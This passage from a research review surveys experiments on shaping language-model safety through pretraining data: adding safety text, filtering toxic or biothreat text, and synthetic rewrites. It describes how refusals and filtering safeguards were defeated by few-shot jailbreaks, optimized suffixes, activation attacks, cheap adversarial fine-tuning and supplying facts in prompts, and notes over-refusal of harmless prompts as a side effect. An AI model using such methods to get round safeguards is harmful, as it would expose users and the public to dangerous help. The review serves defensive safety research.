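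The two studies seem to disagree about whether early exposure is enough. One possible reason is that data mixed in throughout pretraining still appears at the end, while Lu and colleagues' safety-first branch received none in its last stretch. Feng and colleagues also used the same data that post-training would repeat, and they measured prediction loss, where the effect of early exposure may fade more gradually than it does in refusals. Neither study shows when safety text is most useful in a full pretraining run, which would require experiments that vary its timing across the whole run.

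### Checks on the measurement

The sources of the safety text contained 2 of the 520 AdvBench test prompts, 3 of the 200 from XSTest and 196 of the 1,000 from BeaverTails. Nearly all the BeaverTails overlaps were exact copies. Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts before computing the erosion figures above. Repetition was another concern, because they had only 219 million tokens of safety text and repeated it to fill the window. A branch that saw the text only once kept most of the protection. It lost 35.3 points on XSTest, almost the same as the full safety branch.

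The main refusal scores come from a keyword search over the first 64 tokens of each answer, which can miss unusually worded refusals. To check the scores, Lu and colleagues generated longer answers and scored them with WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize refusals by their meaning. Average protection over five prompt sets was 9.3 points with the keyword search and 8.2 with WildGuard. The better branch was the same under both methods in every case, although protection on AdvBench was 3.1 points with the keyword search and 1.4 with WildGuard.

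One of those five sets, OR-Bench-Hard, contains safe or borderline prompts that a good model should mostly answer. The safety branch kept 12.8 more points of refusal on this set, measured by WildGuard, which is as large a gap as on the unsafe XSTest prompts. So the safety window preserved a general tendency to refuse, including refusals that users don't want. WildGuard's harmfulness ratings showed at most a weak difference between the two branches' answers.

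This makes the 8.2 points a less impressive safety gain. Part of the reason may be that such weak models can't give much harmful help. Both branches scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option exam where guessing scores 25%. Each lost refusal could matter more in a more capable model, but the experiment can't show whether the safety window would still protect such a model.

### Other models and longer pretraining

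All six branches come from a single pretraining run, and the three seeds vary only the post-training. Sharing a run makes the branches easier to compare, but another run might behave differently. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, even models pretrained on the same data broke on different jailbreaks.

Lu and colleagues repeated the web and safety branches on Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, at about 50 billion tokens. Refusal fell 25.3 points in the web branch, from 84.3% to 59.0%, and 10.5 points in the safety branch, from 79.6% to 69.1%. The safety branch therefore lost 14.8 points less, though it also started with somewhat less refusal to lose. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard was the same in both Pythia branches, so the extra refusals of harmless prompts may be avoidable. It is reassuring that the effect had the same direction in two runs from different model families, but its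 size clearly varies.

A bigger doubt is whether the effect survives in models trained for as long as released ones. Lu and colleagues added the same 500-million-token windows to later OLMo checkpoints:

| Tokens before the window | Window as a share of those tokens | Overall protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| About 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

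(These figures include the overlapping prompts, so the first is 9.1 rather than 8.2.) The 3.0-point difference at 504 billion tokens had a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, so it could easily be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, the safety branch finished 4 points below the web branch on XSTest. Both branches still refused more than 80% of the requests on average after DPO, far more than either early branch, so the longer-trained model was much less fragile to begin with.

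Lu and colleagues attribute the weakening to the window's shrinking share of training. To support this, they tested shorter windows at the 49-billion-token checkpoint. A window of 50 million tokens, or 0.1% of training to that point, still gave clear protection, while 5 million tokens gave almost none. But a 0.1% window gave an uncertain result at 504 billion tokens, which suggests that how far training has progressed also matters. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supports that possibility. In its experiments with code, specialized data worked well at a high share of the mix when it was introduced early, and raising the share later could not make up for a late start.

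If only the share matters, a developer could restore the effect at 4 trillion tokens with a window of about 40 billion. That is more than 180 times as much safety text as Lu and colleagues had, and language models would probably have to write most of it. Olmo 3's midtraining phase runs to 100 billion tokens, so a window of this size is plausible. If the obstacle is how much training the model has already had, even that much safety text might do little. Running the 40-billion-token window on the 4-trillion-token checkpoint would distinguish the two explanations, at a small fraction of the cost of a new pretraining run.

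## Removing toxic and harmful text before refusal training

A developer can also delete harmful text from the pretraining data without replacing it. There is little evidence that this makes later refusals harder to break. In several experiments the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, and some researchers concluded that a model has to see harmful text to learn to refuse harmful requests. They may be right, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and most of the experiments used the same filter, which also removes a lot of harmless text.

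### Training only on the safest text

In an experiment that much of the later discussion starts from, Maini and colleagues first scored every pretraining document for safety, from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages and gave a short reason for each score. Two models then scored the whole corpus: Qwen 2.5-7B, which followed the same scoring instructions, and a small classifier trained on the GPT-4o-mini scores plus about 9,000 toxic texts from the forum 4chan and two toxicity datasets. Maini and colleagues gave each document the higher of its two scores because they cared more about catching unsafe text than about keeping safe text.

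Keeping only the pages that score 0 on this scale removes a lot of text that few people would call harmful. A page scores 1 for mild profanity or a reference to alcohol. It scores 2 for casual medical or financial advice, or for a brief, indirect mention of politics or religion. A passing mention of weapons or self-harm scores 3, and slurs, extremist beliefs and detailed references to crime score at least 4.

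Maini and colleagues pretrained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on their whole corpus and another on only the score-0 documents. They call the whole corpus "raw", but it consisted of FineWeb-Edu, programming questions, mathematical text and the synthetic Cosmopedia textbooks, so it was probably much cleaner than ordinary web text even before safety filtering. Both models then received the same instruction tuning, in which about 10% of the examples taught refusals.

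At that point, all the models had attack success rates near zero on four standard sets of harmful requests. They differed only after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of school math problems, which raised the rate to 38.8% for the model trained on the whole corpus and 43.8% for the model trained on score-0 text. This result is about whether refusals survive further training and isn't evidence about jailbreak prompts.

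Maini and colleagues give one figure for each corpus, so their data can't show how much the figure would change in a second pretraining run. Chang and colleagues provide a rough guide. In their collection of 150 models, a single model estimates the average non-refusal rate of its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two single models is then

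√2 × 3.44 ≈ 4.9 points.

Even if two corpora had the same effect on refusals, a model trained on one would differ from a model trained on the other by 5 points or more about 30% of the time.

This guide is imperfect because Chang and colleagues measured non-refusals to jailbreak prompts and did no fine-tuning after the refusal training. Fine-tuning on mathematics adds randomness, and they cite earlier work in which the random seed of benign fine-tuning changed how harmful a model became. The noise in the GSM8K result could therefore be larger, but it could also be smaller because Maini and colleagues used plainer prompts and a judge that counts only harmful answers. The 5-point gap may be real, but a single pair of models is weak evidence for it.

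The filter may also have removed a lot of harmless text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) applied the safety classifier to a sample of the Olmo 3 pretraining data and used Claude Opus 4.6 to rescore some of the flagged documents. Of 975 documents the classifier had scored 5, Claude rated only 2.7% as severe and 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, search-engine spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. Claude also lowered the scores of 85% of the documents rated 3 and 98% of those rated 4.

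Claude may be too lenient, and the audit covered only documents that the classifier had scored 3 or higher, so it can't show how much harmful text the classifier misses. Still, the disagreement is large enough to matter. Filtering out the flagged documents removes some harmful text and a lot of harmless text, and either loss could affect how the model later behaves.

### Adding toxic forum posts

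In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues added toxic text to a clean corpus instead of removing it. Their toy model of overlapping features had suggested that a concept becomes easier to isolate, and so easier to suppress, when the training text contains more of it. To test this, they pretrained versions of OLMo-1B on C4, a cleaned web corpus, mixed with posts from 4chan. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points and trained two models with different seeds for each share.

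The models trained on 4chan text seemed to develop a clearer concept of toxicity. Li and colleagues found the direction in each model's activations that best predicted whether a text was toxic, then listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to it. In the model trained without 4chan text, about 6 of the 50 were toxic words, compared with 11 in the model whose training data was 25% 4chan text.

The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets. ToxiGen contains statements, some of them hostile, about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings. Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rated the continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10% 4chan text.

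| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

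Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With every treatment, it became less toxic than the clean model. One treatment, steering, shifts the activity of 30 attention heads (small components inside each layer) away from toxicity as the model generates text. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased but stayed below the clean model's level. DPO also worked best at a 4chan share of 10% to 15%.

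Strong steering exaggerates the benefit because it damages the model's general ability. Li and colleagues measured this damage using the model's loss in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better. Strong steering raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23 in the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 in the clean one. Weak steering gives a fairer comparison because it left the two models with almost equal losses, 2.65 and 2.63. The 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen.

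The DPO result matters most for refusal training because developers use DPO to train refusals. When pretraining included 10% 4chan text, toxicity after DPO on the helpfulness-focused UltraFeedback data was 11 points lower on ToxiGen and 17 points lower on RealToxicityPrompts than without it. After SFT, the difference was only about 2 points on each benchmark.

However, Perspective API rates how offensive a text sounds, not whether it complies with a harmful request. Polite, accurate instructions for making a bomb could get a low toxicity score, and a refusal that insults the user could get a high one. So even if developers can easily steer a model away from slurs, it may still help users commit crimes.

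In a test that comes closer to refusal, Li and colleagues used optimized suffixes to attack the clean model and the 10% model on 200 harmful requests from AdvBench. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the 10% model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%. The difference with steering is 15 requests, or about 1.5 standard errors, before allowing for variation between pretraining runs. The test compared the models only with and without steering, so it didn't involve refusal training.

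The experiment also doesn't compare filtered web text with ordinary web text, because C4 had already been filtered and hardly any developer would use a corpus that is 10% 4chan. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more toxic text also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 billion tokens for the clean model to 25.7 billion for the most toxic one. Keeping the clean text constant was sensible, because replacing some of it would have caused a different problem, but the extra data could account for part of the effect.

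The study's strongest result is that toxicity after treatment changes fairly smoothly with the share of 4chan text across six mixtures, with two runs each. Random differences between runs would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The result is good evidence that exposure to toxic text can make toxic language easier to suppress, but weaker evidence about refusals.

### Attacks on the filtered models

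O'Brien and colleagues tested refusals more directly. They took two of Maini and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, one pretrained on unfiltered data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They attacked both with a many-example prompt (a few-shot attack), a single optimized suffix meant to work on many requests, and disturbances to the models' internal activations. They also fine-tuned the models for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with harmful answers. GPT-4o then graded answers to 250 requests not used in the attacks on whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

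The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to the few-shot attack and only slightly more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning. Both models resisted the suffixes and the activation attacks fairly well, so those attacks are a weak test of filtering. These results are averages that include versions of each model with extra defenses. One of those defenses, circuit breaking, worked well against the attacks. It trains a model so that harmful requests no longer produce their usual internal activity.

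The few-shot result is the clearest sign that filtering might weaken resistance to jailbreaks, but it isn't obvious why it would. The examples in the prompt show the model exactly how to comply, so it might not need to have seen such behavior in pretraining. That could explain why filtering doesn't help, but not why the filtered model does worse. The filtered model may rely more on the prompt when it deals with an unfamiliar kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this, and they warn against assuming that results from such small models apply to large ones.

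After fine-tuning on mathematics, the model trained on the safest text complied more often than the unfiltered model, but after fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model complied slightly less often. The two kinds of fine-tuning may have different effects, because training on harmful answers has to teach the filtered model something it had seen less of. The differences are small enough, though, that one or both could be noise.

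The two studies are not independent, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained. If the filtered pretraining run happened to produce an unusually fragile model, new attacks on it would expose the same weakness. They would make the measurement of that model more reliable, but they wouldn't show whether another run on the same data would behave the same way.

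### Filtering without repeating other text

Minder and colleagues pretrained new models and controlled the comparison more tightly. They mainly studied the effect of adding moral commentary to pretraining documents, but they also trained an unfiltered baseline and a filtered one. They trained both baselines at two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

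The filtered model processed the same documents in the same order as the unfiltered model, but any document with a safety score of 3 or more contributed nothing to its training loss, so it never learned to predict that text. In the larger experiment, these documents made up 5.5% of the tokens. This is close to pure deletion, because no other text replaced them and the model didn't read the remaining documents more often. Both models then got the same SFT, with safety prompts making up 10% of the examples.

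Minder, Jiao and colleagues published preliminary results for the smaller models in a forum post. Across five sets of attacks, including role-play, persuasion and optimized suffixes, filtered models were as safe as the unfiltered model or slightly less safe. The absolute differences were probably small. The best model with moral commentary had an average attack success rate of 1.7%, which was 63% lower than the unfiltered baseline, so the baseline rate was about 4.6%. Filtering could have lowered that rate by a few points at most.

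Filtering didn't protect refusals from later fine-tuning either. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material, and the ASR for direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When they mixed 3,000 examples from the original safety training into the chemistry data, the ASR was about 2% for every model. For a developer who controls the later fine-tuning, including some safety data matters far more than any effect of filtering seen so far, but it doesn't help against someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it without that data.

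A variation on the commentary experiment supports the exposure explanation better than the plain baselines do. Minder and colleagues kept the commentary but removed the documents from the training loss. The model could still read a harmful passage and learn to write the criticism that followed, but it no longer learned to predict the passage. It was less safe than the model that learned to predict both, though safer than the baselines without commentary. Both models learned from commentary, so a lack of commentary can't explain the difference between them. The effect could still vary between pretraining runs, and this comparison doesn't test whether learning harmful text would help without the criticism.

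### Why a filtered model might do worse

The usual explanation for these results, that a model needs exposure to harmful text to recognize harmful requests, doesn't fit well with one detail of the experiment by Maini and colleagues. The model trained on the safest text had an ASR near zero right after refusal training, so it could recognize the test requests at that point. It had apparently learned enough from the many harmful requests in the refusal data. It then lost more of its refusals during the mathematics training.

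Exposure could still matter if models more easily forget concepts they first learn late in training. Feng and colleagues' experiments on early data exposure, described earlier, support that idea for subjects such as music. Nobody has tested it for the concept of harm, but researchers could by running the classifier test suggested earlier both before and after the mathematics fine-tuning.

Another explanation is that filtering makes the training text less varied. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which toxicity filtering made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas. The models trained by Maini and colleagues showed no such general decline, averaging 42.8% on nine standard tests when trained on the whole corpus and 42.7% when trained on only the safest text.

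Weak mathematics can't be the main reason the score-0 model lost more refusals during the mathematics fine-tuning. The model started out slightly worse on GSM8K, at 5.7% compared with 7.0%, so it may have had to change more. But another of Maini and colleagues' models, trained with added safety text, started at only 4.7% and had an ASR of 20.0% after the same fine-tuning. A loss of variety in tone or subject matter could still play a part, because the nine tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning.

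Repetition is a third possible explanation. A filtered corpus is smaller, so training on it for the same number of tokens repeats some documents more often. It isn't known whether this makes refusals more fragile. Repetition can't explain the results from Minder and colleagues, who repeated documents equally often for the filtered and unfiltered models and still found no benefit from filtering. Nor can it explain the advantage of the 4chan models, because Li and colleagues trained every model on the same clean text.

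Most of the differences in refusal could well be due to chance. The results do lean in one direction, and it would be surprising if general filtering for toxic text strengthened refusals a lot at these model sizes. The strict filter in the artificial world of drugs helped a lot, but it did so by removing facts that the harmful answers depended on, which a filter for insults and violent language mostly doesn't do.

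It is still unknown whether general filtering weakens refusals by a few points, and finding out would take many more pretraining runs. If the noise is similar to what Chang and colleagues found, a study would need about eight runs on each corpus to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. A well-funded research group could afford that at 1 billion parameters. A useful study would also compare several thresholds on the safety scale, because removing pages that promote violence could easily have a different effect from removing every page that mentions alcohol.

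## Removing dangerous technical knowledge

A successful jailbreak makes a model try to answer a harmful request, but the model's knowledge limits how good the answer can be. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, as O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can extract it. If the pretraining data never contained that knowledge, the model can only guess unless the attacker supplies the missing facts, either in the prompt or through further training.

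Filtering technical text out of pretraining data lowers a model's scores on dangerous biology questions and has little effect on its scores in other subjects. It also takes more fine-tuning to undo than the post-training safeguards it has been compared with. But filtering is a separate safeguard from refusal, and only one of the experiments below tests whether a filtered model can still learn to refuse.

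### Filtering biology text from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models, varying only how strictly they filtered out text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion were a mix with more scientific papers and question-answering data.

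The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues has two stages. The first is a blocklist of technical terms. A Llama model extracted terms from about 15,000 papers on the subject, and the team kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to those papers. Any document containing at least two of them goes to the second stage, a classifier that decides whether to drop it. The strong filter skips the classifier and drops everything the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant, so the strong filter also removes a lot of harmless biology.

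O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 "robust" questions. Another version presents each option to the model separately and counts the one it rates most probable as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on every test in the table.

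| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the robust questions, the strong filter removed nearly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. When the answer options were hidden, it removed the entire lead. Some of the filtered model's remaining multiple-choice score may therefore come from skill at comparing options rather than knowledge of biology.

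This is firmer evidence than the toxicity experiments provide. The 8.5-point gap on the robust questions is more than three times the standard error from having 868 questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tried four combinations of strict and lenient filtering across the two parts of pretraining, and all four models scored between 34% and 37%. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model by 2 points each, so the filtered models did not do badly because they had seen fewer such questions.

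Anthropic found a smaller effect in the same direction. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained pairs of models with and without it. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. That is a third of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing:

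(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33.

There was no significant loss on tests of prose, code or general knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's accuracy on test documents can be misleading. When they used their most accurate classifier, a large prompted model, to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the combined filter slightly raised the WMDP score instead of lowering it. They suspect that their machine-written test documents were too unlike real pretraining data. Developers also use such filters for released models. OpenAI filtered "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

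### Attacking a model that has nothing to refuse

The *Deep Ignorance* models had no refusal training for an attacker to break, so an attack on them succeeds if it raises their score on the biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which they applied after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small sets of extra weights at several layers of the model. On harmless text, it preserves the model's original activations. On text about the dangerous subject, it pushes the activations towards right angles with the original ones, scrambling the information later layers would have used. A stronger version adds latent adversarial training, in which an optimizer alters the activations to bring back the unwanted behavior while the model is trained to resist it.

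Neither filtering nor circuit breaking was clearly better against attacks that only change the prompt. One attack put 16 solved biology questions in the prompt, and another used an optimized string meant to work on many questions. Filtering gave some protection against both. It did better on average than circuit breaking against the optimized strings, but worse against the solved questions. Models with both defenses resisted the solved questions and direct disturbances to their activations better than models with filtering alone.

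The two methods differed much more clearly under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 24,453 papers about the filtered subject for two passes, or 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. They estimate that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training methods. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking, as one would expect if circuit breaking only blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights.

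Ten thousand steps is still not much of a barrier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good training data to be harder to get. They note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. But the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so data may be much less of an obstacle when the knowledge is already published. Filtering should protect better against someone who needs knowledge that is rare, scattered or unpublished.

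### Putting the facts back through the prompt

An attacker who has a relevant document may not need to fine-tune the model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for someone with the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Models with circuit breaking still did badly, because the method also disrupts how a model processes text on the subject.

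This is the best argument for combining the two methods, since each covers a weakness of the other. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and put the abstract in the prompt, every defense failed, including the combined ones.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. A filtered model with a search tool could look up a missing fact, but so could the person using it, as O'Brien and colleagues note. The model would help more if the attacker had trouble understanding the documents or combining information from many of them. The 1,000 questions don't test that, because each answer appears in a single abstract.

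### Replacing true documents with false ones

O'Brien and colleagues also tried synthetic data, expecting false information to protect better than missing information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the papers on the filtered subject in two ways. One version changed technical details but would still look plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced much of the content with basic school biology, which made it partly nonsensical. The researchers mixed these documents into the last 50 billion tokens of strongly filtered pretraining.

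The false documents gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone. They seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice tests, but on most other measures they were more likely to raise biology scores than lower them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents, though false, still made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately introduced unrelated errors rather than a consistent set of false beliefs.

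In the artificial world of drugs described earlier, rewriting harmful statements also did worse than deleting them. In both cases, the synthetic text exposed the model to a subject that deletion would have removed. A more consistent set of false documents might work better, but for now deletion is the safer way to remove knowledge.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They removed medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, because models large enough to show dangerous abilities were too expensive for them to train. In their corpus, FineWeb-Edu, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter would have let many short medical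 passages through. It would also have discarded a lot of non-medical text, since about half of the tokens in the documents it flagged were not medical.

A model can learn a surprising amount from short passages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, then used the labels in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them, as in the filtered baseline of Minder and colleagues. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

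Rathi and Radford pretrained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, measured how well each predicted medical text, and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an unfiltered model would need about 1/7,000 of that model's compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

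The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little or no loss in other subjects, although token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would count this answer as a success even though it is wrong.

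Filtering has to start early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, leaving the first 40% of pretraining unfiltered made loss masking about ten times less effective. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that adding safety text helped only at the end of pretraining. The two results are compatible if a model keeps most of the facts it learns early, while later text can easily change its tendency to refuse. In that case, a developer who filters only the midtraining data would get little of the benefit.

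When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it removes more useful text, so the model needs more training to reach the same level in other subjects.

### Does the protection grow with the model?

Larger models lose more from filtering, but it is less clear whether the loss also becomes harder to reverse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to replace its activations on the unwanted subject with random ones. At 1.8 billion parameters, reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as reversing RMU, and reversing token removal took 13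 times as many.

The factor of 1.5 is much lower than the factor of more than ten that O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering. The gap may be due to the studies' different model sizes, post-training methods and measures of recovery. It may also be because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more text than necessary, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance missed documents against false alarms. If the second explanation is right, the durability of document filtering depends heavily on how much relevant text gets through.

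Maiwald and colleagues pretrained models on protein sequences instead of language, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out viral proteins lowered performance on them, and the drop was greater in larger models. Performance on other proteins was mostly preserved. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. This took three to six times as much compute at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, but even the most expensive recovery cost less than $80. They pretrained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so the exact trend with size is uncertain.

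As model size increased, recovery took a smaller share of the original pretraining in Rathi and Radford's models but a larger share in the protein models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same number of tokens at every size, which could account for the difference. It is not safe to extrapolate either result to models hundreds of times larger. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

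Developers may be able to do more than filter out dangerous text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. If that factor held for larger models, an attack that costs $50 against filtering alone would cost more than $1,000. That would deter casual misuse but would do little to deter a well-funded group.

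### Teaching filtered models to refuse

Ideally, a model should refuse questions about a dangerous subject even if it knows nothing about it, because confident wrong answers can do harm and because a user may supply the missing facts in the prompt. Filtering could make these refusals harder to teach if a model has to know a subject to recognize it. Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter models.

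They first trained each model to chat, then fine-tuned it to give one-sentence refusals to common health questions and normal answers to ordinary requests. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds. They then tested the models on new prompts of both kinds, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which responses were refusals.

| Pretraining | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
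|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Token loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as medical questions |

Token removal made refusal easier to teach, while the document-filtered model had trouble telling which prompts to refuse, partly because of the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary requests and was only slightly behind the unfiltered model on medical ones, though token removal was still clearly ahead.

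They argue that this happens because a model can learn to refuse a subject by noticing that the words are unfamiliar. This is easier than recognizing toxicity, since insults and threats use words that also appear in harmless text. To support this explanation, they trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. In the larger models, these classifiers could tell medical tokens from others almost as well with filtering as without it. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities, and it weakens the case that filtering a technical subject must damage refusals.

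The explanation doesn't account for the poor result with document filtering. The document-filtered model may have seen enough scattered medical terms to recognize them, but not enough to learn the subject well. The difference could also be partly chance, because there was only one pretrained model for each kind of filtering and the three seeds varied only the refusal training.

The doubled refusal rate is also limited evidence about robustness. If token removal doubled the rate, the unfiltered model refused at most half of the medical questions, so its refusal training was fairly weak to begin with. Rathi and Radford used plain questions without jailbreaks, and they didn't fine-tune the models again to see whether the refusals lasted. They measured how well a model generalizes from examples of refusal, not how easily someone can break those refusals.

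Refusing a subject because it is unfamiliar also has a drawback. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it much harder for small models to tell neurology from infectious disease, though the models could still separate medicine from everything else. Such a model could learn to refuse all of medicine but would struggle to refuse only the dangerous part. The ordinary requests in Rathi and Radford's test included no medical questions, so the test didn't measure how often a filtered model would refuse harmless questions close to the forbidden subject.

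## Adding synthetic safety text to pretraining

Instead of deleting harmful text, developers can have a language model rewrite it to explain the harm, turn it into an example of a refusal, or add a comment that judges it. Several groups have pretrained small models on text like this. After similar refusal training, those models usually complied with fewer harmful requests than models pretrained without it, and some of the differences are larger than any that filtering out toxic text has produced. The reason is less clear, because much of the added text closely resembles refusal training, and these models may have done better simply because they had more of it.

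### Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons

Maini and colleagues sorted text by the safety scores described earlier, which run from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They kept the text that scored 0 and used language models to turn the rest into new text.

Llama 3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, using 12 prompts for formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. Each new version had to explain why its subject was sensitive, and each sentence had to be safe when read alone. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text contains more than 100 billion tokens.

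Maini and colleagues turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations to make the dialogues more varied. A Llama model then rewrote the dialogues as "moral education" articles, which teach the same lessons in the style of an educational website.

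They added these kinds of text one at a time and pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at each step. Every model then went through nearly the same instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, followed by benign fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Pretraining data | ASR after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Whole corpus, no safety text | 38.8% |
| Score-0 text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
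| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags and special decoding | about 8% |

As in the filtering experiment, all of these models had rates near zero right after refusal training, so the table shows only how well refusals persisted through further training.

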